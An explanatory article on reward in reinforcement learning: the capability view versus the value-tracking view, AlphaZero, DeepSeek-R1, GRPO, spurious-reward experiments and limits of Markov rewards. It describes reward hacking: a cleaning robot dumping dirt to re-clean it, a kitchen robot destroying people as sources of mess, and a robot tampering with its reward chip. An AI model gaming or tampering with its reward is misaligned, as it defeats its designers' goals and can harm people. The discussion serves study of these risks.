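# Reward in reinforcement learning: a route to intelligence or a measure of human values

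## What reward is in reinforcement learning, and the two views of it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, without being shown the correct action for each situation. The program acts, receives a number called the reward that scores how well it is doing, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward over time. Engineers have used the method to train programs that play Go and chess, to control robots and, more recently, to shape the behaviour of the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

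Researchers mostly agree on how to define reward but disagree about why it matters. Some treat it mainly as what drives an agent to become intelligent, and hold that almost any reward will do if the environment is rich enough. Others treat it as a statement of what people want, and expect problems when that statement is wrong. Much of the disagreement comes from conflating questions that have separate answers.

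### The loop of agent and environment

A reinforcement learning problem consists of an agent, which makes decisions, and an environment, which is everything the agent interacts with. At each time step, the agent receives information about the state of the environment and picks an action. One step later, the environment returns a reward and a new state, and the cycle repeats. The agent's history is the sequence S₀, A₀, R₁, S₁, A₁, R₂ and so on, where S is a state, A is an action and R is a reward.

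The boundary between the agent and the environment can fall inside the machine. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, count a robot's own body, with its sensors and motors, as part of the environment. The usual convention also places the mechanism that computes the reward outside the agent, even if it is a chip inside the robot, because the reward defines the task and the agent should not be able to change the task at will. This mathematical convention does not physically stop a robot from tampering with the chip.

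The reward function is the rule that determines the reward at each step. It can be simple. A chess program might get +1 for a win, -1 for a loss and 0 for everything else. A robot in a maze might get -1 for every step before it escapes, so the shortest route earns the most reward.

What the agent tries to increase is the return, the sum of rewards over time. If the task has a natural end, a plain sum works. If it goes on indefinitely the sum can grow without limit, so researchers usually count later rewards for less:

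Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Here Gₜ is the return from time t onwards, and γ (gamma), the discount rate, is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts. At γ = 0.9 a reward on the tenth step from now counts about 39% as much as one on the next step, and a steady reward of 1 per step forever adds up to 10. Many learning algorithms use an identity that follows from the formula, Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γGₜ₊₁, which means that the return from now is the next reward plus the discounted return from the step after.

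A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, formally the probability of each action in each state. A value function is the agent's learned estimate of the return to expect from a given state if it follows a given policy. Unlike reward, which is immediate, value includes the rewards expected later. A chess move that sacrifices a queen earns no reward at the time, for example, but it may lead to a position of high value. Most of the work in reinforcement learning goes into estimating values well, because the agent receives rewards directly from the environment but has to learn values from experience.

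"Value" in this technical sense means a numerical estimate of future reward and has nothing to do with human values. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) complain in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* that using the same word for this estimate and for moral principles muddles the literature on language models.

Today's language models are trained with two main kinds of reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, developers train a reward model to predict those judgements, and the language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, an automatic check determines the reward, for instance by comparing the answer to a maths problem with the known solution or by running a program against its tests.

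### A robot with three dirty tiles

A small example shows how much the choice of reward function matters. A cleaning robot has ten steps and a floor with three dirty tiles. In each step it can clean one tile, rest, or dump dirt back onto one tile. Its designer is considering two reward functions.

- Reward A gives +1 for each tile the robot cleans.
- Reward B gives -1 for each tile that is dirty at the end of each step.

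Both look like reasonable ways to ask for a clean floor. After cleaning the three tiles, the robot could rest for the remaining seven steps, or it could alternate between dumping dirt on a tile at one step and cleaning it up at the next.

| Behaviour | Dirty tiles at the end of steps 1 to 10 | Total under A | Total under B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, then rest | 2, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 3 | -3 |
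| Clean, then dump and re-clean | 2, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 | 6 | -7 |

The two rewards rank the behaviours in opposite order. Dumping earns the highest possible total under A, which is 6, and resting earns the highest possible total under B, which is -3. Discounting does not correct A's ranking. With γ = 0.9, the totals under A are 2.71 for resting and 4.33 for dumping, and under B they are -2.90 and -5.09.

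The value function explains how a learning algorithm would learn to dump dirt. Under A, dumping dirt earns no immediate reward, but it leaves a tile to clean, and cleaning earns a point. With seven steps left, the best achievable return is 3 from a spotless floor and 4 from a floor with one dirty tile. An agent that learned these values accurately would rate the dirtier floor higher.

The example adapts one from Russell and Norvig's standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence* (1995), in which they warned that an agent scored on the dirt it cleans up might bring in a fresh load every morning. They explained that a designer might choose this measure because weighing dirt is easier than determining how clean a floor is. In a later edition of the same chapter, *Intelligent Agents*, the agent dumps all its dirt back onto the floor at once and starts over. That version is worse, because if the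 robot above could soil all three tiles in a single step, cleaning and dumping in rotation would earn 8 points under A and -15 under B.

The chapter's remedy is to score the state of the floor, with a point for each clean square at each time step. On a floor of fixed size over a fixed number of steps, this equals reward B plus a constant, so the two produce the same ranking. The chapter's general rule is to measure what one wants in the environment and let the agent work out how to achieve it. Reward A breaks this rule because it rewards an activity. A designer could patch A by deducting a point for every tile dumped, so that the cycle would total 2 against 3 for resting, but only after spotting the loophole.

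### Reward as a driver and reward as a statement

If the robot moved from its ten-step floor to a real house, it would need much the same abilities to score well under reward A as under reward B. It would have to recognise dirt in bad light, find its way around furniture, remember which rooms it has covered and predict where mess will appear. One group of researchers regards this as the important fact about reward. On their view, which we can call the capability view, reward matters mainly because it drives intelligence, and a wide range of rewards can do so.

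Its main proponents are Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, and David Silver, Satinder Singh and Doina Precup, who wrote *Reward is enough* with him when all four worked at DeepMind. They suggest that the path to general intelligence may be "quite robust to the choice of reward signal". They give the example of a kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness. In a real kitchen, they argue, it would need perception, memory, motor control and enough social intelligence to encourage young children to make less mess.

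The paper does take some account of what people want, since it allows for rewards that come from people, such as a thumbs-up or a survey answer, as a way to pose goals that nobody can write down in advance. But its main claim is about where abilities come from, and the paper gives little guidance on which reward a designer should choose.

For the other group, that choice is the main problem. If the kitchen robot were given reward A, social intelligence would be just as useful to it, but it would use that intelligence to encourage the children to make more mess. On this value-tracking view, a reward must represent what people want, and an error in it becomes more dangerous as the agent becomes more capable. "What people want" here means the intended goal, which is what the designer or user wants whether or not the reward captures it. In the example, the intended goal is a clean floor, and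 reward A is a proxy, or stand-in, that matches the goal for three steps and then stops matching it. Researchers call the dumping reward hacking, which means getting high reward from behaviour that defeats the intended goal.

People on this side propose different things. Stuart Russell, co-author of the textbook with the dirt example, has been giving the general warning for three decades. Dylan Hadfield-Menell has worked with him on what a machine should take its instructions to be. Lambert and colleagues cite work by the two of them and two co-authors on whether a system should respond to the preferences people state or to those they imply. Jan Leike proposes learning the reward from people. In a 2018 passage that Lambert and colleagues quote, he and his co-authors claimed that this approach is neutral between ethical outlooks as long as there is enough feedback. Lambert and colleagues add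 that the organisation building the product then has to decide whose preferences count. Steven Byrnes starts from neuroscience and asks what reward function would lead a brain-like AI to care about people.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) made the most direct reply to the capability view in *Scalar reward is not enough*. They argue that even if rewarding an agent with a single number could produce general intelligence, building it that way would carry unacceptable risks of unsafe or unethical behaviour. In one of their examples, software agents trade home-generated electricity for householders, and each agent is rewarded for comfort and low bills. Bluffing in the market may well be the best strategy under that reward, but society would not accept it. They also object that Silver and colleagues call for developing general AI without acknowledging safety or proposing a suitable reward.

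The two views disagree less than the papers' titles suggest. Two rewards could both produce a capable robot even if only one of them produced a robot worth owning. The capability view, if correct, strengthens the case for worry, because it implies that a badly chosen reward could produce an agent as able as a well-chosen one. But the two sides still disagree about facts and priorities. On the facts, Vamplew and colleagues accept that a single reward number can account for some abilities, such as knowledge and imitation, but deny that it can account for others, such as adapting to new tasks or all of social intelligence. On priorities, Silver and colleagues invite other researchers to join the effort to build powerful reward-maximising agents, while Vamplew's group wants people who understand AI safety to temper that effort.

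### Three questions that writers often confuse

**Does maximising reward produce intelligence?** On the capability view it does, and Silver and colleagues call this the reward-is-enough hypothesis. The robot on its ten-step floor is no evidence for it. *Intelligent Agents* describes a similar toy world with two squares, in which an agent cleans its square if it is dirty and otherwise moves to the other one. If each clean square earns one point per step and clean squares stay clean, no agent can expect to do better than this one-line rule, yet nobody would call it intelligent. The hypothesis therefore depends heavily on the environment being complex enough to require more than a simple rule, and any test of it has to look at complex environments.

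The reward hypothesis is the claim that reward can express any goal. According to Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, Sutton formulated it in 2004 as the idea that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time. Silver and colleagues warn in a footnote against confusing it with their own similarly named hypothesis, which is about the abilities that arise from pursuing any one such goal.

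The cleaning robot shows why someone might doubt it. Reward B gives -10 to a floor with one dirty tile for ten steps, and also to a floor with ten dirty tiles for one step and none for the other nine. The owner may care a good deal about the difference. Squaring the number of dirty tiles at each step before adding would give -10 and -100, so a single number can capture this preference. Whether a suitable number always exists is an open question. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) discusses the common suspicion that it does not, and that reducing a purpose to a single scalar loses some of its nuance.

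A trained agent does not necessarily pursue its reward. The learning algorithm changes the policy to make actions that led to high returns more likely. Once training is over, an engineer can switch the reward off and the policy will run as before. What the agent then aims at, if anything, depends on what it learned. Suppose a robot is trained on reward B in a house where all the dirt is dark and all the tiles are pale. Even though nothing is wrong with the reward, the robot may learn to remove dark specks rather than dirt. In a house with speckled marble, it might then keep scrubbing the same clean tile.

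Evolution selects for reproduction, yet Vamplew and colleagues point out that animals need not represent reproduction internally as a goal. They seek food, water, company and sex, and offspring result. The parallel with reinforcement learning is loose, because natural selection works across generations and does not score an animal at each moment of its life. Still, the quantity a process optimises can differ from the goals of what it builds. If trained agents' goals can differ from their reward in the same way, then picking B over A removes one way for the robot to go wrong but leaves another.

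## The claim that maximising reward is enough for intelligence

*Reward is enough* makes two claims that are easy to confuse. The first, which Silver and colleagues call the reward-is-enough hypothesis, is that we can explain intelligence, and the various abilities that make it up, by how they help an agent to get as much reward as possible from its environment. For example, a squirrel that has to stay fed needs to recognise good nuts, handle them, choose where to bury them, remember the spot and mislead rivals about it. According to the hypothesis, its perception, motor control, planning, memory and social intelligence are all means of reducing hunger.

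This claim does not explain how the squirrel got its brain. "Reward is enough" makes a second claim, conjecturing that powerful agents that learn by trial and error in complex environments "will in practice give rise to sophisticated expressions of intelligence". If so, the paper argues, the conjecture offers a complete path to artificial general intelligence. The conjecture could be false even if the hypothesis is true, for instance if this kind of learning took longer than anyone could wait.

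Silver and colleagues hypothesise that abilities arise without anyone rewarding them specifically, as by-products of pursuing an ordinary goal such as food or a clean kitchen. This is a much stronger claim than the trivial one that an engineer can produce almost any behaviour by rewarding exactly that behaviour, say with a point each time a program labels an object correctly. They extend the hypothesis to general intelligence, which researchers often measure across many separate tasks. They argue that one reward in one rich environment would be enough to produce it, because a long life there already contains sufficient variety.

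### The argument step by step

The argument has three premises:

1. In a rich environment, such as the natural world, many different abilities help an agent to earn reward.
2. An agent cannot earn a high reward there without those abilities.
3. An agent that learns by trial and error can come to earn a high reward.

The hypothesis needs the first two, and the conjecture needs all three. Much of the argument depends on the step from "help" to "cannot do without", which "Reward is enough" in places makes look easier than it is. The paper says that if an environment needs social intelligence, maximising reward will produce it. That follows directly, since an agent that lacks something it needs for the maximum has not reached the maximum. But whether real environments need these abilities for the rewards people would actually set is open to dispute.

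### Pebbles and paperclips

The paper's most important claim for the wider debate is that many different rewards would lead to intelligence. Silver and colleagues illustrate it with an agent that gets +1 each time it collects a round pebble. Nobody chose this reward to teach other skills, but to do well the agent may have to tell pebbles from other objects, find its way to beaches and understand how tides move pebbles. To do better still, it may have to use vehicles, persuade people to help, quarry rock, invent new machinery or found a pebble-collecting corporation.

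How much of this the agent learns also depends on how far ahead it looks, which the designer chooses too. Suppose it can either pick up one pebble per step forever, or spend 30 steps building a machine that then collects m pebbles per step. With a discount rate of γ, the first plan is worth 1/(1 − γ) and the second γ³⁰m/(1 − γ), so the machine is worth building only if m exceeds 1/γ³⁰. That threshold is about 1.35 pebbles per step at γ = 0.99 and nearly 24 at γ = 0.9. With the lower γ, the agent would do better in many worlds to keep picking up pebbles by hand.

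An agent would learn nothing from some rewards. If it got +1 at every step whatever it did, every policy would be optimal, including standing still. "Reward is enough" allows for this, since it claims only that "many" reward signals would work.

Silver and colleagues also suggest that an agent's goal and the power to produce intelligence are often "orthogonal", meaning that the two can vary independently. This resembles the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds, roughly, that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. But Bostrom's thesis is about which combinations are possible, whereas Silver and colleagues are describing what training tends to produce. His thesis could be true even if no training process could turn a reward for collecting pebbles into a highly intelligent pebble collector. If Silver and colleagues are right,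 training could produce such combinations in practice, at least where agents end up pursuing the reward that trained them.

Bostrom's best-known example is a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. In the critique *Reward is not enough*, Glukhov (2022), a researcher at the bank JPMorgan Chase, describes the paperclip maximiser as a variant of the reward-is-enough hypothesis. A pebble-collecting agent that quarries, recruits people and forms a company does look much like it. Bostrom accepts, as Silver and colleagues do, that a pointless goal could produce such an able agent. Silver and colleagues see this as good news, because nobody has to find a special reward for intelligence, whereas Bostrom sees it as a warning that intelligence will not correct a bad goal.

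*Reward is enough* does not consider how the pebble agent might treat people who wanted to keep their beach. It comes closest to such questions when it allows people to supply the reward. In one footnote, for example, a person occasionally inspects the robot's kitchen to judge how clean it is. Another footnote allows an agent's internal reward to differ from the designer's goal, provided the designer chose that reward to serve the goal. The paper never discusses AI safety, or what a capable agent would do if the feedback were wrong.

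### Shortcuts, slow learning and innate knowledge

The second premise fails wherever an agent can easily earn a high reward. The one-line rule that cleans a two-square floor as well as possible is a harmless example. Glukhov gives a harmful one, in which a kitchen robot could maximise cleanliness permanently by destroying every source of mess, including the utensils, the pets, the children and their parents. The robot would then not need the social intelligence to encourage children to be tidier.

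This only partly works as an objection to the hypothesis. Destroying a household against its will would take perception, planning and some cunning, so the robot would still be intelligent, though it would lack some of the abilities listed in the hypothesis. It is a much stronger objection to owning the robot. Glukhov argues that somebody has to constrain the robot from outside, that a more capable robot needs more constraints, and that the owner must check them again whenever a toddler or a parakeet joins the family. The robot cannot learn by trial and error that it must not kill. Glukhov accepts that a designer could write the constraints into the reward or the environment, but points out that a human would then have supplied much of the intelligence.

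He also mentions simulated financial markets in which "zero intelligence" traders produce believable behaviour, because the rules of the market do most of the work. Complicated results in a complicated environment are therefore weak evidence that the agents in it are clever. (An agent might also find a way to interfere with the reward itself, which a later section takes up.)

The main worry about the third premise is sample efficiency, meaning how much experience an agent needs before it learns something. Imagine a lock that opens after 20 correct choices in a row, with four options each time and no reward until it opens. There are 4²⁰ sequences, about 1.1 trillion, and an agent with no other clues can only try them one after another. Silver and colleagues concede that one can construct environments in which learning fails, and they do not guarantee that learning will be efficient. They reply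 that an agent in a natural environment can learn from much more than the reward. It can predict its next observation, learn a value function that gives it feedback before the reward arrives, and watch other agents. This is a reasonable answer to the lock example, since the real world is full of clues, but it is, as they acknowledge, a hope about future algorithms.

Learning by trial and error also comes too late for some purposes. "Reward is enough" gives the example of a newborn gazelle that has to run from a lion before it has had any chance to learn about lions. The paper accepts that an environment can demand innate knowledge, which evolution or a designer must provide, and argues that the balance shifts towards learned knowledge as environments get richer and lives get longer. This fits the hypothesis well enough, because the paper counts reproductive success as one possible reward,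 but it does limit the conjecture. Whoever builds an artificial gazelle has to decide what it should know at birth, and Glukhov objects that such knowledge is always specific to the job, so a single general reward no longer explains the result.

Glukhov complains more broadly that the hypothesis revives behaviourism, the school of psychology that explained behaviour through stimuli, responses and reinforcement. Silver and colleagues had anticipated this objection and answered that a reinforcement learning agent can build and use an internal state. Glukhov replies that even the radical behaviourists never denied internal states and only thought them secondary.

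His most interesting example comes from coding theory. The simplest way to protect a message from errors is to send it several times, and he grants that something like reward could determine how many repetitions are worthwhile. A block code is far more efficient because it adds a short summary to each block of data, which the receiver can use to repair errors. He says that people invented block codes and that no agent trained to maximise a single reward could have. But he doesn't prove this, and optimising is hard to distinguish from inventing. For example, Silver and colleagues say that a program that only maximised wins at Go discovered new openings.

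### Abilities that came from imitation

Language models raise a different difficulty, because they acquire grammar, factual knowledge and much mathematics and programming by predicting human text in pretraining, before anyone gives them a reward. Silver and colleagues knew in 2021 that this approach was succeeding, but they argued that it would not be enough, because people also use language to get things done and no body of text can cover every situation a speaker will meet. More generally, they thought that learning from a fixed set of data could solve only problems whose solutions were already largely in the data. For example, they wrote that a large record of squirrels collecting nuts is unlikely to show how to build a nut harvester.

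The success of language models does not refute the hypothesis that reward is enough, because the hypothesis allows that other methods could also be enough. A defender could add that the training text comes from people who were pursuing goals in a rich environment, so the model inherits what they learned from reward. But developers have found an easier way to produce many of the abilities listed in "Reward is enough", which makes the hypothesis less important as a plan for building AI.

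Precup's slides for a winter 2025 course at McGill University, based on the paper by Silver and colleagues, have the subtitle "Maybe better: Interaction + Goals are enough". The new wording emphasises having a goal and acting in the world to achieve it, with reward as one flexible way to represent the goal. It also makes the contrast with imitation clearer, since a model that only predicts text has no such goal and doesn't act in the world. In the slides, Precup describes the original paper as a thought experiment. She names the natural world as an environment rich enough for reward to suffice, and concedes that most environments in reinforcement learning research are not.

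### AlphaZero and DeepSeek-R1

Silver and colleagues' best evidence in 2021 was AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself. Its reward was 0 until the last move, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Earlier Go researchers had worked on openings, shapes, tactics and endgames separately and struggled to combine them. AlphaZero learned them together, and the same algorithm then learned chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess). *Learning to Play* (2026) calls it surprising that one architecture could manage all three games, and describes AlphaZero as the first program to be both general and strong.

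AlphaZero beat Stockfish, the leading conventional chess program, while examining about 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million, according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). It had to be much better at selecting which positions to examine.

AlphaZero supports the idea that a single simple reward can produce many specialised abilities. It is little help in judging whether the choice of reward matters, because in each game the reward was for winning, which was exactly what the designers wanted. Board games are also far simpler than a kitchen. Glukhov compares AlphaZero to a set of matchboxes that learns to play hexapawn, a game with six pawns, by adjusting the probability of each move after wins and losses, and says that the difference is only one of quantity.

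The Chinese company DeepSeek provided a more recent test in January 2025 with its language model R1. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) published the peer-reviewed account, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, that September. The reward was about as simple as AlphaZero's. According to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*, the model tried to solve mathematics and coding problems and received 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

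The training algorithm, GRPO, has the model write several answers to the same question and compares their rewards. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

The algorithm makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. If two answers out of eight are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. The method therefore needs a model that already gets some answers right.

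DeepSeek first applied this to its base model, which had learned only to predict text, without showing it any worked examples of reasoning. The January preprint, *DeepSeek-R1*, reports that the resulting model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 71.0% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for school students. Taking the most common of many answers to each problem raised the score to 86.7%. The final R1 model had additional training under human supervision, which seems to have contributed little to its mathematics. Nature Asia's summary of the published paper gives scores of 77.9% for R1-Zero and 79.8% for R1 on a mathematics benchmark.

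This is impressive support for the power of a simple reward. But the base model was trained on a vast amount of human reasoning before reinforcement learning began, and a score alone cannot show how much of the ability came from the reward.

### Does the reward add abilities or bring them out?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to separate the two by comparing base models with versions trained with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. They gave each model many attempts at every problem and measured pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct.

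The number of attempts can change which model scores higher. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of two problems, while the trained model has a 90% chance on one and no chance on the other. With one attempt per problem, the trained model averages 45% and the base model 5%. With 128 attempts, the base model has a 99.9% chance of solving each problem (1 − 0.95¹²⁸), while the trained model averages 50% because it almost certainly solves the first problem but never the second.

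In the experiments, trained models did better with one attempt, but base models caught up and overtook them with tens or hundreds, in mathematics, programming and problems that involved images. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. During one training run, accuracy on the first attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell. By contrast, when Yue and colleagues tested an already released model that had learned from solutions written by the stronger DeepSeek-R1, it beat its base model at every number of attempts. They conclude that current reinforcement learning makes models better at finding solutions they could already reach, but does not add fundamentally new ways of reasoning.

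With enough attempts, a model might guess the right number, so the team checked the hardest solvable problems in one set by hand. For 24 of the 25 that the base model answered, at least one attempt contained valid reasoning. In programming problems, a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests.

I find a different objection more troubling, which is that whether reward "adds" an ability depends partly on what counts as already having it. A student who solves a problem once in 200 tries, and cannot tell which try was right, does not have the ability in the ordinary sense. If training raises that to nine times in ten, it seems odd to say that the student learned nothing new.

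The study also covers only part of what Silver and colleagues had in mind. Its models had between 7 and 32 billion parameters and answered self-contained problems in a single turn, which is far from a rich environment. Yue and colleagues say that longer training, better exploration and repeated interaction with an environment might change their results. *Reasoning or Memorization?*, discussed below, includes a case in which training with correct rewards took a model past a best-of-16 baseline. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) goes further, claiming in its full title that a curriculum can take models "beyond the base model". Researchers therefore disagree about whether reinforcement learning can extend what a base model can do.

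### Random rewards

If the choice of reward hardly matters, even a very bad reward should work. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Spurious Rewards* by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with five different rewards. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems.

| Reward | What earns a 1 | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
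|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | The correct answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | The untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Format | Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Rewarding answers at random produced nearly three quarters of the gain that came from marking them correctly. This at first seems to be the most extreme form of the pebble argument.

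Shao and colleagues instead explain that the Qwen model already had a good method, writing Python code, but did not always use it, so almost any push towards that method helped. Before training, the model wrote code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, against 28.0% for the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%. The researchers also got much of the improvement without training. When they made the model begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python", its score rose by 15 points. The same opening lowered the score of a Llama model of similar size by more than 20 points.

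A coin toss gives every answer an average advantage of zero, so it is less obvious why it should push the model in any direction. Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, a safeguard in GRPO that limits how far one update can move a probability. If the limit is 20% either way, a word with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. For a word with a probability of 0.9, the upper limit would be 1.08, which has no effect because a probability can't exceed 1. Clipping therefore restricts random increases for rare choices but not for common ones, and the model drifts towards whatever it already tended to do. When the researchers switched clipping off, they no longer saw a reliable gain.

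Other researchers dispute this account. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes entropy, a measure of how varied the model's answers are. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, describes a rival explanation in which the clipping effect is too small to matter and the gains depend on how strong the model already is.

A third possibility is that the test problems were in the model's training data. When researchers gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reconstructed the rest in 54.6% of cases, according to the same review, against 3.8% for a Llama model. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) suggests that spurious rewards switch the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested the idea on newly generated calculations that no model could have memorised.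 Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily on these with correct rewards and showed little or no reliable improvement with random ones, and its performance collapsed when the reward was inverted. Shao and colleagues had found a similar pattern on the 2025 AIME, whose questions were newer than the models. Correct rewards had a clear advantage there, while the others changed scores by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

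Memorisation cannot fully explain the gains from random rewards, though. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) also used newly generated problems and still found such gains in some runs. They tested copies of OLMo-2 that its developers had saved at many points during training and released. Early copies barely improved even when rewarded for correct answers. Later copies improved with those rewards but hardly at all with random ones. Random rewards could produce large gains only in copies saved after the developers had started adding selected high-quality and task-focused text to the training data.

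In one experiment, Mao and colleagues trained a copy from just before that change and another from just after it on the same answers, with the same random rewards. When the earlier copy had written the answers, it gained an average of 0.6 points over 16 runs, and the later copy gained 4.5. The later copy's best run went from 13.5% to 80.0%, so a few lucky runs account for much of the effect. But since both copies had the same answers and rewards, the difference in their gains must come from what they had learned beforehand.

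The spurious-reward result therefore shows the effect of pretraining and does not support the claim that intelligence is robust to the choice of reward. That claim is about agents that acquire abilities because their goal requires them. If every answer has an even chance of earning a point, every policy has the same expected reward, and maximising it favours no ability over any other. The incorrect-answer result does not support the claim either, because a model that fully maximised that reward would get those training problems wrong. In the February 2026 revision of their abstract, Shao and colleagues similarly warn that large gains from random rewards need not "reflect genuine capability improvements".

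A fair test of the pebble argument would be to start several copies of the same untrained agent in one rich environment, give each a different but coherent goal, and see whether they developed similar abilities. None of these experiments did that. In the AlphaZero experiments, the game changed whenever the goal did, and the language models already had most of their abilities before they were trained with reward.

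## Whether one number can express any goal

The pebble argument requires only that some rewards be rich enough to produce intelligence. To represent what people want, a reward must match their particular goal. Sutton's reward hypothesis implies that such a reward exists, since it holds that maximising the expected sum of a single number can capture any goal. He means this to cover people too. In a 2023 discussion that Taha reports, he and the philosopher Julia Haas applied it even to moral judgement, where social approval might act as a reward for picking up one's litter.

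If one number cannot express every goal, the view of reward as a route to intelligence is only slightly weakened, because an agent could still become intelligent from a reward for collecting pebbles. The view of reward as a measure of human values is weakened more, because any reward for a goal that cannot be expressed this way is a proxy, however careful the designer.

The hypothesis does matter to the capability view in one way. The computer scientist John McCarthy defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Michael Bowling, John Martin, David Abel and Will Dabney point out that this definition implies solving reinforcement learning is enough to build AI, if every goal is a matter of maximising reward.

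### Two rooms and two buttons

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and can convey it to a learning agent, Bob, only by choosing a reward function. They consider three kinds of task:

- A set of acceptable policies. Alice sorts all of Bob's possible policies into good and bad.
- A partial ordering of policies. Alice might mark some as excellent, some as good and some as terrible, and leave the rest unranked.
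- A partial ordering of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions of a fixed length. Alice might prefer reaching the goal safely within thirty steps to not reaching it at all.

A reward function expresses the task if its returns from the starting state rank the policies or trajectories in Alice's order. Abel and colleagues consider only Markov rewards, the standard kind in reinforcement learning, which depend on what is happening now and not on what happened earlier. They prove that each of the three kinds of task includes some that no Markov reward can express.

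Suppose a robot alternates between a left room and a right room whatever it does, and each room has a red button and a green button. Alice wants it to press different colours in the two rooms and does not mind which goes where. If x is the reward for a press in the left room and y the reward for a press in the right room, a robot that starts on the left and always presses colour a there and colour b on the right has the return

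V(a, b) = (xₐ + γy_b) / (1 − γ²)

Therefore, V(red, green) + V(green, red) = V(red, red) + V(green, green). If both of the policies Alice wants earned 10, the two she doesn't want would total 20, so at least one of them would earn 10 or more. No choice of rewards can put both good policies above both bad ones. In general, a policy that takes an optimal action in every state is optimal, so if red and green are both optimal in each room, choosing red in both rooms is optimal too.

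The task becomes possible if Alice only wants to rule out the policy of choosing green in both rooms. She can give less reward for green than for red in each room, and the other three policies will all earn more than that one. But she can't make those three earn exactly the same amount without making the fourth equal to them.

Abel and colleagues also found these failures in randomly generated tasks. They drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions, and tested 200 sets for each setting. Nearly every setting included some sets that no Markov reward could express. Rewards could express fewer of the sets when the acceptable policies differed more from one another.

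The problem in the two-room example is a lack of memory rather than the use of a single number. If the state includes the last button the robot pressed, Alice can give +1 whenever the new colour differs from the last one, and the robot will do what she wants. Researchers have built more general versions of this fix. One is the reward machine, which tracks how far the agent has got through a task and sets the reward accordingly. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that reward machines can produce an ordering of policies that Markov rewards cannot. Ordinary reward machines are poorly suited to tasks that involve counting, and *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) extends them to handle such tasks.

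Memory makes learning harder, though. With two buttons, there are more than a billion possible histories after 30 presses, and an agent can't learn a separate value for each one.

### Five conditions on preferences

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* gives a more complete answer. Bowling and his co-authors treat a goal as preferences between histories (sequences of observations and actions) and between lotteries that produce different histories with different probabilities. They prove that a Markov reward can represent such a goal if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms. The first four are the conditions for rational choice that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in the 1940s.

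**Completeness** requires a person to prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. Someone who thinks that justice and mercy cannot be compared violates it. Finding two options incomparable is different from being indifferent between them. If you were indifferent between two holidays, a small discount on one would decide it, but a judge torn between a just sentence and a merciful one may still be torn if the merciful one is made slightly more merciful.

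**Transitivity** requires anyone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z to prefer X to Z, which rules out cycles. An individual's preferences may meet this requirement, but a group's often don't. Suppose three people rank three chatbot answers, from best to worst, as XYZ, YZX and ZXY. By two votes to one, the group prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. No scores can fit these preferences, because X would have to score higher than itself. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) shows that this limits reward models trained on pooled judgements. A model that represents the answers in too little detail can't distinguish some that people can tell apart, but even if it captures every detail, the pooled judgements may still form a cycle that no single score can fit.

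**Independence** is the condition that if you prefer A to B, you should still prefer A when a coin toss might replace your choice with a third option. Goals with a limit on risk can break this rule. Suppose a courier firm wants as many deliveries as possible, provided the chance of an accident is at most 1%. A slow plan makes 10 deliveries with no risk, and a fast plan makes 20 with a 2% risk, so the firm prefers the slow plan. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the van goes out. The slow plan then averages 5 deliveries with no risk, and the fast plan averages 10 with a 1% risk, which is within the limit, so the firm now prefers the fast plan.

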